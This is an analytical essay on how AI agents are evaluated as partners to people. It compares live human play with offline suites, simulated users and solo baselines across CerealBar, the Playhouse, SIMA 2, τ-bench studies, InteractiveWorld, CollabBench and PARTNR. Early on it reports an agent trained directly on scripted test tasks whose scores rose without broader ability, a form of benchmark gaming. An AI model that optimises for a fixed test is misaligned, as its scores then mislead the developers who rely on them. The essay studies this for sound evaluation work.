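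A neural network then learned to assign each moment a value U, which should be higher after a positive mark than before it and lower after a negative one. During further training, the agent's reward at each step was the change in this value:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Here xₜ is everything the follower has seen and read up to step t. If the task is to put a tissue roll in the bath, the agent can earn a reward for picking up the roll and another for placing it correctly.

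In live play, the leaders judged the new agent successful 89% of the time. The paper reports this as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies a human rate of about 96% or 97%. The agent therefore scored 7 or 8 points lower than people and failed about three times as often, in 11% of cases compared with 3% or 4%.

The human rate is much higher in the live test than the 73% on the suite. In the live test, the leaders made up the tasks and judged the results themselves, while the suite used chosen scenarios, a fixed time limit and separate raters. Because of these differences, comparing the agent's 89% in live play with the annotators' 73% on the suite doesn't show that the agent had overtaken people.

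Abramson and colleagues also trained one agent directly on the six scripted test tasks, using the checking program's result as the reward. The agent did well on those tasks but badly on a new version of the suite. They describe it as struggling with humans, but the evidence they cite is its performance on the suite, which used instructions from people but had no live leader.

The new suite had 162 instructions from episodes in which people deliberately tried to challenge an agent. One was "Bring me 2 water swimming objects", and another was a request for three objects in ascending order. Practising only requests of the form "Put X next to Y" gives an agent little reason to learn what either instruction means.

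This result limits how far the earlier correlation of 0.64 can be trusted, because that figure came from agents that had learned by copying people, without being rewarded for scripted tasks. Among such agents, a higher scripted score was a sign of broader ability, but an agent trained on the tasks themselves can raise its score without gaining that ability. The Standardised Test Suite could have a milder version of this problem. If developers test 500 agents on the same 160 scenarios and keep the best, some of that agent's advantage will be specific to those scenarios. New scenarios and occasional live tests would help reveal this.

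### Easier instructions for weaker agents

The live results are also biased, because people gave weaker agents somewhat easier instructions. DeepMind's researchers noticed this but didn't report how much easier the instructions were, so the effect on the published scores is unknown, though even a moderate difference in difficulty can matter.

Suppose a human follower succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, while an agent succeeds on 90% and 50%. If half of the tasks are hard for both, the human succeeds 94% of the time and the agent 70%, a gap of 24 points. If leaders then notice that the agent struggles and make only a fifth of its tasks hard, its success rate rises to 82% and the gap falls to 12 points. The agent has not improved, and leaders have stopped requesting some tasks that a human follower would have done.

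CerealBar's score limits this bias. A leader there can also make easier requests, but the pair then collects fewer cards and scores fewer points. In the Playhouse, the only result is the success rate, so easier requests make the agent look better.

One remedy is to have independent raters sort the instructions by difficulty, then calculate each follower's success rate as if everyone had received the same mix. In the example, this would restore the 24-point gap. This remedy works only if the leaders still gave the agent some hard tasks. If they stopped asking it for towers altogether, the data can't show how well it would have built one.

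The suite avoids the problem by giving every agent the same instructions, but the choice of instructions can matter too. Abramson and colleagues compared an agent trained with replayed human leaders to one trained with a program as the leader. The two did about equally well in live play and on the original suite, but the program-trained agent did worse on the suite of challenging instructions. Leaders in the live test may not have given enough hard instructions to reveal the difference. This could happen even if they didn't go easier on the weaker agent, since people who aren't trying to challenge an agent will mostly make ordinary requests.

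Which result matters more depends on what the agent is for. The tie in live play may be all that matters to someone who wants an agent to fetch things, but a developer who expects users to make more ambitious requests should worry about the difference on the harder suite.

### A second comparison with 45 participants' choices

In *IDAT*, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) also examine whether offline and live tests agree. Their agents came from a 2022 competition to place coloured blocks in a Minecraft-like world by following written instructions. The offline score, F1, compares the blocks an agent added or removed with the changes it should have made, and a perfect score is 1.

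For the live test, each participant played the same building task with two different agents in random order and then chose the better one, without knowing which was which. The team recorded 45 of these comparisons:

| Agent | Offline F1 | Live comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 (54%) |

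Brain Agent came first on both measures, while the baseline and MHB-Pegasus swapped places. Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation between the offline scores and people's preferences, but the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. The baseline beat MHB-Pegasus in 9 of their 15 direct comparisons. If people had no preference between them, one of the two would still win at least 9 of 15 about 60% of the time. Brain Agent's wins, 10 to 7 and 7 to 6, are no more convincing. The team would have needed about 190 comparisons for each pair of agents to reliably detect a true preference of 60% to 40%.

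The design was good because each person judged both agents on the same task, so differences between strict and lenient participants mattered less than they would with separate ratings. But participants had to choose a winner even if they saw no difference. They also commented that none of the agents completed the tasks, so many of their choices may have been between two failures.

The comments are more informative than the ranking. Participants complained that the agents didn't respond to commands, placed blocks imprecisely or ignored instructions. Participants also gave very specific instructions to correct mistakes. The offline test couldn't measure how an agent handled those corrections. It also didn't allow for structures that had the right shape but were slightly out of place, which a person might have corrected by giving the agent one more instruction.

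### SIMA 2 and human players

The agents in these studies are several generations old. Google DeepMind's newer SIMA 2 uses a Gemini language model and plays many 3D games, including the Playhouse, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can hold a conversation, ask for clarification and follow multi-step instructions, but the available comparison with people uses mostly fixed instructions.

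In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) gave the agent written tasks with a time limit, starting from saved positions in each game. A program checked the results where it could, and five people rated each video for the other tasks. Experienced human players attempted the same tasks. SIMA 2's success rate was close to theirs and about double its predecessor's. It did nearly as well as people at interacting with objects but was further behind in combat and resource gathering.

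The time limits helped the agent. Some were as short as three seconds, and people often failed because they weren't paying attention yet, their connection was slow or they couldn't operate the controls fast enough. The team also reported human results without time limits, which were higher. For most tasks, the untimed results seem the better guide to how useful a human follower would be, since a leader who wants a tree chopped down will usually wait a few more seconds. Combat is an exception because speed is part of the task.

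Some tests contained a series of instructions, and SIMA 2 received each one only after completing the one before. This is closer to a live session than a single task is, but only the timing of the instructions depended on the agent's actions. Their wording was fixed, so an agent that failed a step never got a simpler request or a hint. Human players saw all the steps at once, so they could plan ahead in a way the agent couldn't.

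The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, where it used a set of tasks called MineDojo. New human players succeeded in about 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 MineDojo tasks on their first attempts. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability approaches that of a new human player.

That baseline is low partly because it measures only first attempts. The team found that people learned a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as new. A leader who played for an hour would therefore soon have a human partner who did much better than these percentages. The team warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly. In live play, a leader would need to be patient with a slow follower but give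 directions to one that was searching in the wrong place.

In one test, members of the team could adapt their instructions as they guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game that was new to the agent. It reached a checkpoint called the Campsite. A person can therefore get useful work out of the agent in an unfamiliar game, but it's unclear how much of the success was due to good guidance, because the team didn't report how often it had to repeat or simplify an instruction, or how a human follower would have done with the same leader.

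Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says that using the agent felt more like "collaborating with a companion" than giving commands. This is the developers' impression from their own testing, but it would be fairly easy to measure. Part of SIMA 2's training data came from pairs in which one person watched the game and gave live instructions while another controlled the character. Researchers could have SIMA 2 replace the second person in a random half of such sessions, then compare what the pairs achieved and how the instructors changed their requests.

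In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) still presented SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's general game-playing agent in *From Atari to EVE Online*. They credited it with "human-like play" but gave no new comparison with people. Their planned research in the online space game EVE Online starts in an offline copy, away from live players.

Google DeepMind's agents have become far more capable in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided up the work, wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, with 605 deaths. They used a programming library instead of a screen and keyboard, so the run isn't directly comparable with SIMA 2's tests. The researchers could watch and stop the game but never had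 to intervene. No human instructed the agents after setting the initial goal, so no leader could make instructions easier, harder or clearer in response to their play.

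## Simulated partners: can a language model stand in for the live player?

A simulated partner is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the human's part in a test. Unlike a recording of human instructions, it can respond to what the agent does. If the agent picks up the wrong card, a simulated leader can detect the mistake and repeat the instruction. It also costs far less than a person, can play hundreds of games at once, and starts each one with no memory of earlier games.

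In the notation for live tests, a simulated leader M gives an estimate of S(f, M), but the researcher wants S(f, L), the score with real leaders. The error for agent f is

e(f) = S(f, M) − S(f, L)

If replacing the live player with a simulated partner raises or lowers every agent's score by the same amount, the scores are wrong, but the ranking of the agents and the gaps between them are right. If the error differs between agents, the ranking can be wrong too.

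A good simulated player has to word its requests as people do and leave out what they leave out. It also has to make the kinds of mistakes people make, lose patience at about the same point, and adapt to a weak agent as much as they do.

A failure on just one of these can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose people leave out an important detail in 40% of their requests. Agent A asks about missing details and succeeds on 80% of requests either way. Agent B never asks, and succeeds on 90% of complete requests but only 40% of incomplete ones. With people, A wins by 80% to 70%. A simulator that always supplies every detail would put B ahead by 90% to 80%.

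### Customers who are too helpful

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in early 2026, both in customer service rather than games. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent changes bookings and handles orders for a customer whose part is normally played by a language model.

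Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that customer with 451 people, who each received a written goal and played the customer in a chat. The agent and the 165 tasks stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose language models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Luck probably raised that last figure a little, since it is the highest of many, but doesn't explain why most of the models produced success rates that were too high.

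The simulated customers wrote differently from people:

| | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

A real customer might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain and the models were more likely to politely suggest an alternative. The evidence on complaints is weaker than the rest because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent.

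With UserLM-8B and three other models trained specifically to imitate people, the agent instead succeeded less often than with real customers, apparently because these models were bad at following the instructions for their role. A simulator can therefore produce a realistic success rate without behaving like a real customer, if its excessive helpfulness raises the rate about as much as its incompetence lowers it.

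Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt asking a model to behave more like a person, and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Different groups of people score 92.7 on the same index when compared with each other.

Simulators' ratings are also poor substitutes for those of human partners. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher, and willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher, than the people who had talked to it did.

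### Errors that cancel out in the average

For the second study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. They had first run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chosen three tasks from each of the six levels of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The simulated success rate therefore averaged 50% by design. With American participants, the agent's success rate averaged 45.2%.

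The difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of the first error comes from how the tasks were chosen, because five failures don't prove that a task is impossible. If all true success rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected rate would be 14% after five failures and 57% after three successes in five. On that rough assumption, the simulator was still about 17 points too low on the hardest tasks and 18 points too high on the moderate ones.

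The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

No single simulator can match every group of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. At most difficulty levels, the simulated results were closer to those for Standard American English speakers.

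Each study measured e(f) for only one agent. The results show that simulated scores can be wrong by 10 points or more, but not whether simulators would rank several agents incorrectly.

### InteractiveWorld: a simulated person who obeys

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractiveWorld*, compared several agents and found a much closer match with people. Their test reverses the roles, so the AI leads and the person follows. The AI is an assistant in smart glasses. It sees a simulated home or workplace from the wearer's viewpoint and gives advice in ordinary language. The wearer, called the executor, is either a person or a language model, and turns the advice into commands such as walking to a cupboard or grabbing a cup. At the end, a program checks where the objects are.

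The 120 tasks include cooking for guests with allergies and finding tools in another room. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the executor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 41.7% of the tasks, the most of the twelve assistants.

Comparing the tasks with a recorded version shows why a partner who reacts is useful. Wang and colleagues stopped each episode just before the assistant had to help and asked the model one question about it. On tasks that require step-by-step guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 60% of the questions correctly, the best result of eight models. When a simulated person acted on its advice, Gemini passed only 10% of these tasks, and four of the other seven models did better. The recorded version was easier, since the model had to give only the next useful instruction, and there were just 20 tasks of this kind. Still, guiding someone to the end of a task evidently takes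 a different skill from giving one good instruction.

To check the simulated executor, Wang and colleagues had three people take its place on 36 of the tasks, with four different assistants:

| Assistant | Gemini 3.1 as executor | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 (36.1%) | 15 | 16 | 15 | 42.6% |
| Muse 1.1 | 9 (25.0%) | 10 | 11 | 9 | 27.8% |
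| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 (27.8%) | 8 | 11 | 9 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 7 (19.4%) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 21.3% |

Fable 5.1 came first with every executor, including three other language models that the researchers tried, and Gemini 3.1 came last or tied for last. The order of the middle two is not reliable with either the simulated executor or people. GPT-5.6 Sol passed one more task than Muse 1.1 with the simulated executor, while Muse 1.1 led by 30 passes to 28 with people. That lead came entirely from Person 1, as the other two people had equal results with both assistants.

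The simulator's error also varied between assistants. Its score was 6.5 points too low for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 points too high for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of that size wouldn't move Fable out of first place, but it could easily reverse the order of two assistants a few points apart.

### What three people can establish

Three people are enough to show that the broad result doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator. For Fable 5.1, the simulated executor and a person got the same outcome on 84.3% of tasks on average, while two people did so on 85.2%. Given these pass rates, two executors with unrelated outcomes would agree on only about 52% of tasks.

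But similar results in a small sample don't prove that the simulator and people are interchangeable, and Wang and colleagues don't claim they do. For a single person and a single assistant, 36 tasks leave the difference uncertain by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points either way. Even if the true difference were zero, narrowing this to 5 points would take about 235 tasks. Measuring how much people vary would require testing more people, however many tasks each one did.

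Each person apparently did the same 36 tasks with all four assistants, so by the fourth time they may also have remembered where the tools were. But the simulated executor started afresh every time. Wang and colleagues don't report the order in which people worked with the assistants, so it's unclear which assistants benefited from people's memory.

The close match may also be largely due to how little freedom the simulated person has. It must follow the assistant's instructions and may not guess the answer, choose where to search or repair a bad plan. It completes every task with a perfect assistant and none without help. This makes it easy to credit success to the assistant, which was harder in CerealBar, where leaders could score some of the points alone. But the restrictions also remove most of what people do to adapt to a weak partner. For example, a real person looking for missing keys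 would check the obvious drawer regardless of the assistant's instructions.

The account of the human test doesn't say whether the three participants had to obey the same prohibitions. If they could use some common sense, that might explain why they passed more tasks with three of the four assistants.

An obedient simulator also keeps following instructions no matter how long a task takes. On the tasks for blind and low-vision users that Fable 5.1 passed, it had the executor take 6.75 times as many actions as necessary. These count as successes, but a real person might have given up long before the end.

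Wang and colleagues suggest in their main results that Gemini is a good stand-in for people because all four assistants completed the most objectives with it. This is evidence that Gemini executes tasks well, but not that it resembles a person. The customer-service results are a reason to be suspicious of a simulator when every agent performs well with it.

### CollabBench: partners with different personalities

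Real partners don't all behave alike, and *CollabBench* (2026) tries to reproduce some of that variety. It uses two cooperative games in which the partners are roughly equals. In one, they collect household objects and take them to the right place, and in the other, they cook and serve onion soup.

The researchers built the simulated players in three steps:

1. They gave several language models low, medium or high levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and let them play.
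2. They cut the games into short segments and grouped similar ones. A language model then summarised each group as a player profile, such as someone who hesitates, moves slowly and keeps repeating simple actions.
3. They had a model play according to each profile, while another model looked for contradictions between the player's personality, reasoning and actions. Experts checked the best profiles.

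The resulting players include eager organisers, loners and anxious doubters. They were harder to work with than the standard simulated partner. With them, the household tasks took 9.3% more steps and the cooking score fell by 23.1%.

No human games went into the profiles. They are language models' predictions of how an anxious or independent person would play. The filtering checks whether this behaviour is consistent, but not whether people commonly play this way, or play this way at all. Scores with two different models as the players were strongly correlated (0.82 in the household game). This makes the results less dependent on one model, but both models could misrepresent anxious people in the same way.

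The agents under test included a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training with these simulated players. Training rewarded it for finishing quickly and for communicating in a helpful and supportive way. The table also includes a version that the researchers trained for speed only. Each cell gives the results with the agent as the first and second player in the household game:

| Measure | Base model | Trained for speed only | Fully trained |
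|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to finish | 84.5 / 90.0 | 58.4 / 54.6 | 71.6 / 63.7 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 1.22 / 1.04 | 1.00 / 0.38 | 1.43 / 1.45 |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 2.58 / 2.19 | 2.58 / 1.59 | 3.03 / 3.02 |
| Empathy, out of 5 | 2.50 / 2.30 | 2.45 / 1.41 | 3.33 / 3.02 |

The fully trained agent improved on every measure, and its score in the cooking game also rose, from about 86 points to about 101. The version trained for speed was the fastest but gradually stopped talking to its partner. DeepSeek-V3.1 played the partners and rated the agents' social behaviour. In a small check, its ratings put games in a fairly similar order to human ratings, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77.

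Fifteen people, with a mean age of 21.8, then played the household game once with each of the three versions, for a total of 45 games. Each person had one of three tasks. After each game, they answered five questions about the version they had played with, using a five-point scale. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the base model, and the fully trained version received much better ratings. Participants described the version trained for speed as efficient but cold. *CollabBench* plots the averages without stating them in the text, so it is hard to compare the size of these improvements with that of the simulated ones.

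The simulated games therefore predicted the main result correctly, since training also helped with human players. But they may have overstated how much rewarding social behaviour slows the agent. In simulation, the fully trained agent needed 9 to 13 more steps than the one trained for speed, while the researchers concluded from the human games that rewarding social behaviour didn't seriously affect efficiency. A real partner may lose less time to friendly messages than a simulated one, but with 15 people the test could also have missed a difference of that size.

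As in InteractiveWorld, memory could have affected the human results. Each participant apparently repeated one task with three agents, and the paper doesn't report the order. If the base model usually came first, participants would have been faster with the later agents partly because they already knew where the objects were.

### Searching for failures and measuring success

Simulated partners are most trustworthy when the aim is to find failures. In one cooking game, the agent filled the shared counter with onions and left no room for the dishes, so its anxious simulated partner couldn't serve the soup and the game stalled. The agent's mistake is real even if nobody quite like that partner exists, and a developer can fix it and replay the same situation. But the simulation can't show how often the mistake would happen with people, because that depends on how often people play like that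 partner.

Simulators are also useful for a first ranking of many agents, as long as the differences between the agents are large. InteractiveWorld's evidence supports this use for a simulated executor, who follows instructions. The evidence is weaker for a simulated leader, who has to decide what to ask for, how much to say and when to stop delegating. The simulated customers differed most from real ones in these choices.

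Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The overlap between the two sets can also correct the simulated score:

corrected score = simulated score on all tasks + average of (human − simulated) on the shared tasks

For Fable 5.1 in InteractiveWorld, this gives 41.7% + 6.5% = 48.2%, with a wide margin of error. With 84% agreement between simulator and person, the correction reduces the number of human games needed by only about a third compared with a purely human test of the same precision, even if the simulated games are free. A large reduction requires a simulator that agrees with people on nearly every task.

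None of these studies tested whether a simulated partner adapts to an agent over many games the way people do. Most of the 451 people in the customer-service study had only one conversation, so even its human results contain little long-term adaptation.

CerealBar could be used to test whether a language model adapts to its partner within a game. Human leaders wrote shorter instructions to the 2019 agent than to human followers. Researchers could have a language model lead both kinds of follower, without telling it which is which, and see whether it also shortens its instructions to the agent. If it kept sending the agent long instructions for several cards at once, the scores from those games would be weak evidence of how the agent does with people.

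## Team scores against solo scores: household tasks and a shared maze

The score gap between a human and an agent partnering the same leader can't show whether the leader needed a partner at all. An agent can score well below a human partner and still be useful, or it can slow the leader down so much that working alone would have been faster. Researchers need a solo baseline to tell these cases apart, meaning what one partner achieves alone on the same task.

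In this example with invented numbers, a person plays two different games:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 12 |
| Person with agent | 8 | 8 |
| Person alone | 5 | 10 |
| Score gap | 4 | 4 |
| Points the agent adds | 3 | −2 |

The team score is 8 in both games and the gap is 4. The agent helps in game A, but in game B the person would do better without it, perhaps because correcting its mistakes takes too many turns.

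If S(L) is what leader L scores alone, then

score gap = [S(human, L) − S(L)] − [S(agent, L) − S(L)]

The first bracket is what a human partner adds, and the second is what the agent adds. The gap is only the difference between them, so a gap of 4 could come from an agent that adds 3 points or from one that lowers the score by 2. For CB2, the developers only estimate S(L), at one or two points, but researchers have measured it for household tasks.

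### PARTNR: one person, two people, or a person and a robot

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark from Meta with 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses. A typical task is to move all the dirty plates to the sink. Some tasks also require a particular order, such as clearing the candles off the table before bringing the plates. A program checks the result.

The researchers tested 129 people on 1,000 validation tasks and 1,000 test tasks. One person controlled a human character with a keyboard and mouse, either alone or with a robot partner. A second person or a language model controlled the robot, which could carry objects and open furniture but couldn't wash dishes or turn on lamps. Unlike a CerealBar leader, the person controlling the human character didn't direct the robot. The model had the same task description as that person, had to work out which part to do,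 and couldn't send messages.

The two models were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (70B) and a version with 8 billion (8B) that the researchers had trained further on the larger model's successful plans.

*NOPA* (2023), an earlier study of household helpers, expresses this kind of result as a speedup:

speedup = (steps alone / steps with the helper) − 1

A speedup of 100% means that the helper halves the number of steps, and a negative one means that the person would have been faster alone. Applied to the steps in PARTNR, the formula gives:

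| | Steps, validation tasks | Speedup | Steps, test tasks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | | 3,938 | |
| Two people | 2,370 | 29% | 2,668 | 48% |
| Person with 8B model | 3,443 | −12% | 3,403 | 16% |
| Person with 70B model | 4,268 | −29% | 4,080 | −3% |

On the validation tasks, people paired with the 8B model needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person. The paper's abstract reports these ratios, but with the 70B model they were 1.8 and 1.4 on the same tasks.

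Chang and colleagues write that the test tasks showed the same effect as the validation tasks, but their figures for the 8B model show the opposite. On the test tasks, the person and the robot together needed 535 fewer steps than the person alone, with a 95% interval of roughly 290 to 780 if the games are independent. On the validation tasks, they needed 396 more, with an interval of roughly 200 to 600. Neither result is likely to be due to chance.

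The pair took about the same number of steps on both sets (3,443 and 3,403), but the solo baseline rose by 29%. The robot would have seemed equally useful on both sets to anyone who looked only at the pair's steps.

Chang and colleagues describe the test tasks as harder. Harder tasks may leave more for a partner to do, and the benefit of a human partner also rose, from 29% to 48%. But the paper doesn't report which participants did which tasks or in what order, so differences between people could explain part of the change.

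### How a robot can do a quarter of the work and still cost time

On the validation tasks, the 8B robot carried out 26% of the sub-tasks, but the pair took 13% more steps than one person working alone. With the 70B robot, which carried out 16% of the sub-tasks, the pair took 40% more steps.

Slow responses probably account for much of the difference between the models. In automated tests, the 70B model took about 4.6 seconds to plan each action and the 8B model about half a second. The 70B model succeeded 63% of the time on the test tasks with a simulated partner, compared with 51% for the 8B model. With people, however, the 8B model was faster on both sets of tasks. Chang and colleagues conclude that quick responses matter more than the model's success rate when the partner is a person.

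Duplicated and mistaken work also slows a team down. When two copies of the 70B model worked together, 21% of their successful actions did nothing to advance the task, compared with about 5% for one copy working alone. Sometimes an agent repeated or even undid its partner's work. The pair needed 3,295 steps and the single copy 2,519, although the robot in the pair did about 60% of the sub-tasks. The robot's share of the work is therefore a poor measure of how much time it saves.

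People care about more than time, though. Someone who is tired might gladly accept a task that takes 13% longer if the robot does a quarter of it. The step count doesn't show whether people would accept that trade or whether they liked working with the robot.

Success rates were between 91% and 93% in all four validation conditions, so they are of little use for judging the robot. Each task allowed up to three tries, with an explanation after each failure, and the researchers kept the successful try or, if all three failed, the best one. If the tries were independent, a first-try success rate of about 59% would be enough to produce a 93% success rate within three tries.

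The paper also contrasts people's 93% with 30% for the models, but the conditions differed. The 30% comes from single attempts in which the agents had to recognise objects from camera images and use imperfect motor skills. With perfect recognition and movement, the same model succeeded 73% of the time.

### Robots that did save time, and later work on PARTNR

In *Habitat 3.0* (2023), people finished a household task in fewer steps with a robot partner than alone. Thirty people each moved two objects to new places in a simulated house, ten times alone and ten times with each of two trained robots that used no language. They averaged 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the first robot and 1,015 with the second, speedups of 34% and 23%. The second robot moved more of the objects (44% against 36%) but didn't save more time.

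This task was much easier to share than those in PARTNR. The robot knew from the start where both objects were and where they had to go, so it didn't have to search for anything or interpret instructions. People also adapted to the robot by guessing which object it was heading for and taking the other one, or by stepping aside to let it pass.

PARTNR found a slowdown with models that are now far behind the best ones, and newer models might well do better with people. The later work on PARTNR tasks described here paired models with each other rather than with people. In *LLawCo* (2026), two copies of Llama 3.1 70B could talk while they worked. With the paper's own training method, they needed 2,527 steps, compared with 3,295 for the silent pair. One copy working alone in the original tests needed almost exactly as many (2,519). Communication therefore removed the slowdown from having a partner,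 but the partner still saved no time.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) found that agents coordinated better when they could see what the partner was doing and shared what they knew about objects. Telling an agent to predict its partner's next action lowered success in nearly all settings. According to the paper, a robot can also complete many sub-tasks and still leave the person the last and hardest part. This is another reason not to judge a robot by its share of the work.

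### A maze where the agent decides who moves

In PARTNR the robot was the weaker partner. With a stronger agent, a team can score well because the agent does nearly everything. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a cooking game in which the agent could complete most of the task alone. When people played with it, the team score stayed about the same from round to round, even though the partners' shares of the delivered dishes changed. Pairs of people improved over time. The people playing with the agent were probably learning too, but the team score couldn't show it. The agent's solo score is missing from this comparison.

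In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured the models' solo scores and then had the same models play with people. The game is a maze on a five-by-five grid. The model and the person each control one character, and the game ends when either character reaches the target. Only one character moves per turn, and the pair has ten turns.

The model decides who moves. On each turn it has three options:

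1. Move its own character one cell.
2. Give the move to the person and recommend a direction, which the person may ignore.
3. Give the move to the person without a recommendation.

The model receives the whole maze as a list of open passages, along with both positions. The person sees only the area around their own character. Exactly one route connects any two cells, so it is always clear who is closer to the target, but the prompt doesn't include the distances.

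The game has three starting conditions: the model is five moves from the target and the person seven, both are five moves away, or the person is five moves away and the model seven. Because only one character needs to reach the target, the best plan is to keep moving whichever is closer.

For the solo baseline, each model played 50 mazes alone, starting five moves from the target. GPT 5.6 Sol took the shortest route every time. Command A+ also finished every maze, with a few detours, and Qwen 3.8 27B finished 98%. Command R, a model from 2024, finished only 22%, and 53% of its proposed moves led towards the target.

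The researchers then ran 480 games with people, 40 for each model in each condition. The next table shows how often the model's first decision was to give the move to the person:

| Model | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 28.3% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

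The three strong models involved the person mostly when the person was closer, while how often Command R did so had little to do with who was closer. Command R involved the person less often when that would have helped (42.5%) than when the distances were equal (55%). Averaging the conditions hides this difference and misleadingly makes Command R look like the most cooperative model and the other three seem to neglect their partners.

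The average also depends on which games the researchers chose. The strong models' rate would have been around 80% if the person had been closer in every game, and close to zero if the person had never been closer. Likewise, in any study that reports how often an agent asks for help, a low rate could mean that the agent ignores its partner or that the partner rarely had anything to add.

### What the person added

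When the person was closer to the target, a model playing alone would have needed at least seven turns. With a person, Qwen averaged 5.18 turns, GPT 5.6 Sol 5.45 and Command A+ 6.78, counting unfinished games as ten turns. Compared with a perfect solo game, Qwen and GPT 5.6 Sol each saved more than a turn and a half, while Command A+ saved only about 0.2 turns. Command A+ and its partner didn't reach the target in time in 12.5% of these games.

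When the model was closer or the distances were equal, the strong models had little to gain from involving anyone else, and they did about as well as they did solo. In those games, a team score no better than the model's solo score was not a failure of cooperation.

Command R's pairs finished 17.5% of games when the model was closer to the target, 22.5% when the distances were equal and 45% when the person was closer. At equal distances, the pairs did about as well as the model alone, so the person seems to have added nothing. A person alone, five moves from the target with ten turns to get there, might have finished far more than 22.5% of games. If so, Command R held the person back by giving bad directions and using some of the turns itself. Li and colleagues didn't test people alone, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

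The four human players all helped write the paper, so they presumably knew what the study was about. Each played 120 games on the same ten mazes and could have remembered some of the routes. This may have affected the number of turns, but it can't have affected the first decisions, because the model made those before the person had done anything. Each percentage is based on 40 first decisions, from four runs on each of only ten mazes. These decisions show how models allocate moves at the start of a game, and would have been much the same without a human player.

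The mazes are also tiny, and the person's only advantage was a better starting position. The model could see the whole maze and the person couldn't, so the model had little reason to ask for advice. No model ever gave away its first move without recommending a direction. In a real project, the person often knows something the agent doesn't, and a model that does well in this maze might still fail to ask about it.

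Li and colleagues associate stronger solo ability with more selective use of the person, but that conclusion rests on a contrast between one weak model, Command R, and three strong ones. A model that can't find its own way through the maze probably can't work out who is closer either, so Command R's poor choices may reflect bad navigation rather than poor judgment about when to cooperate.

### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

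Outside games, many experiments have compared human-AI teams with each partner working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They distinguish human augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the team does better than either partner alone.

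If the agent in game A could score 9 points alone, the team's 8 points would be 3 more than the person's solo score but 1 less than the agent's. The agent would have helped the person but scored lower than it could have without them.

To combine experiments with different measures, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

g ≈ (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

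On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better partner alone. The second baseline is slightly too high because it is the higher of two uncertain averages, so the true loss may be a little smaller.

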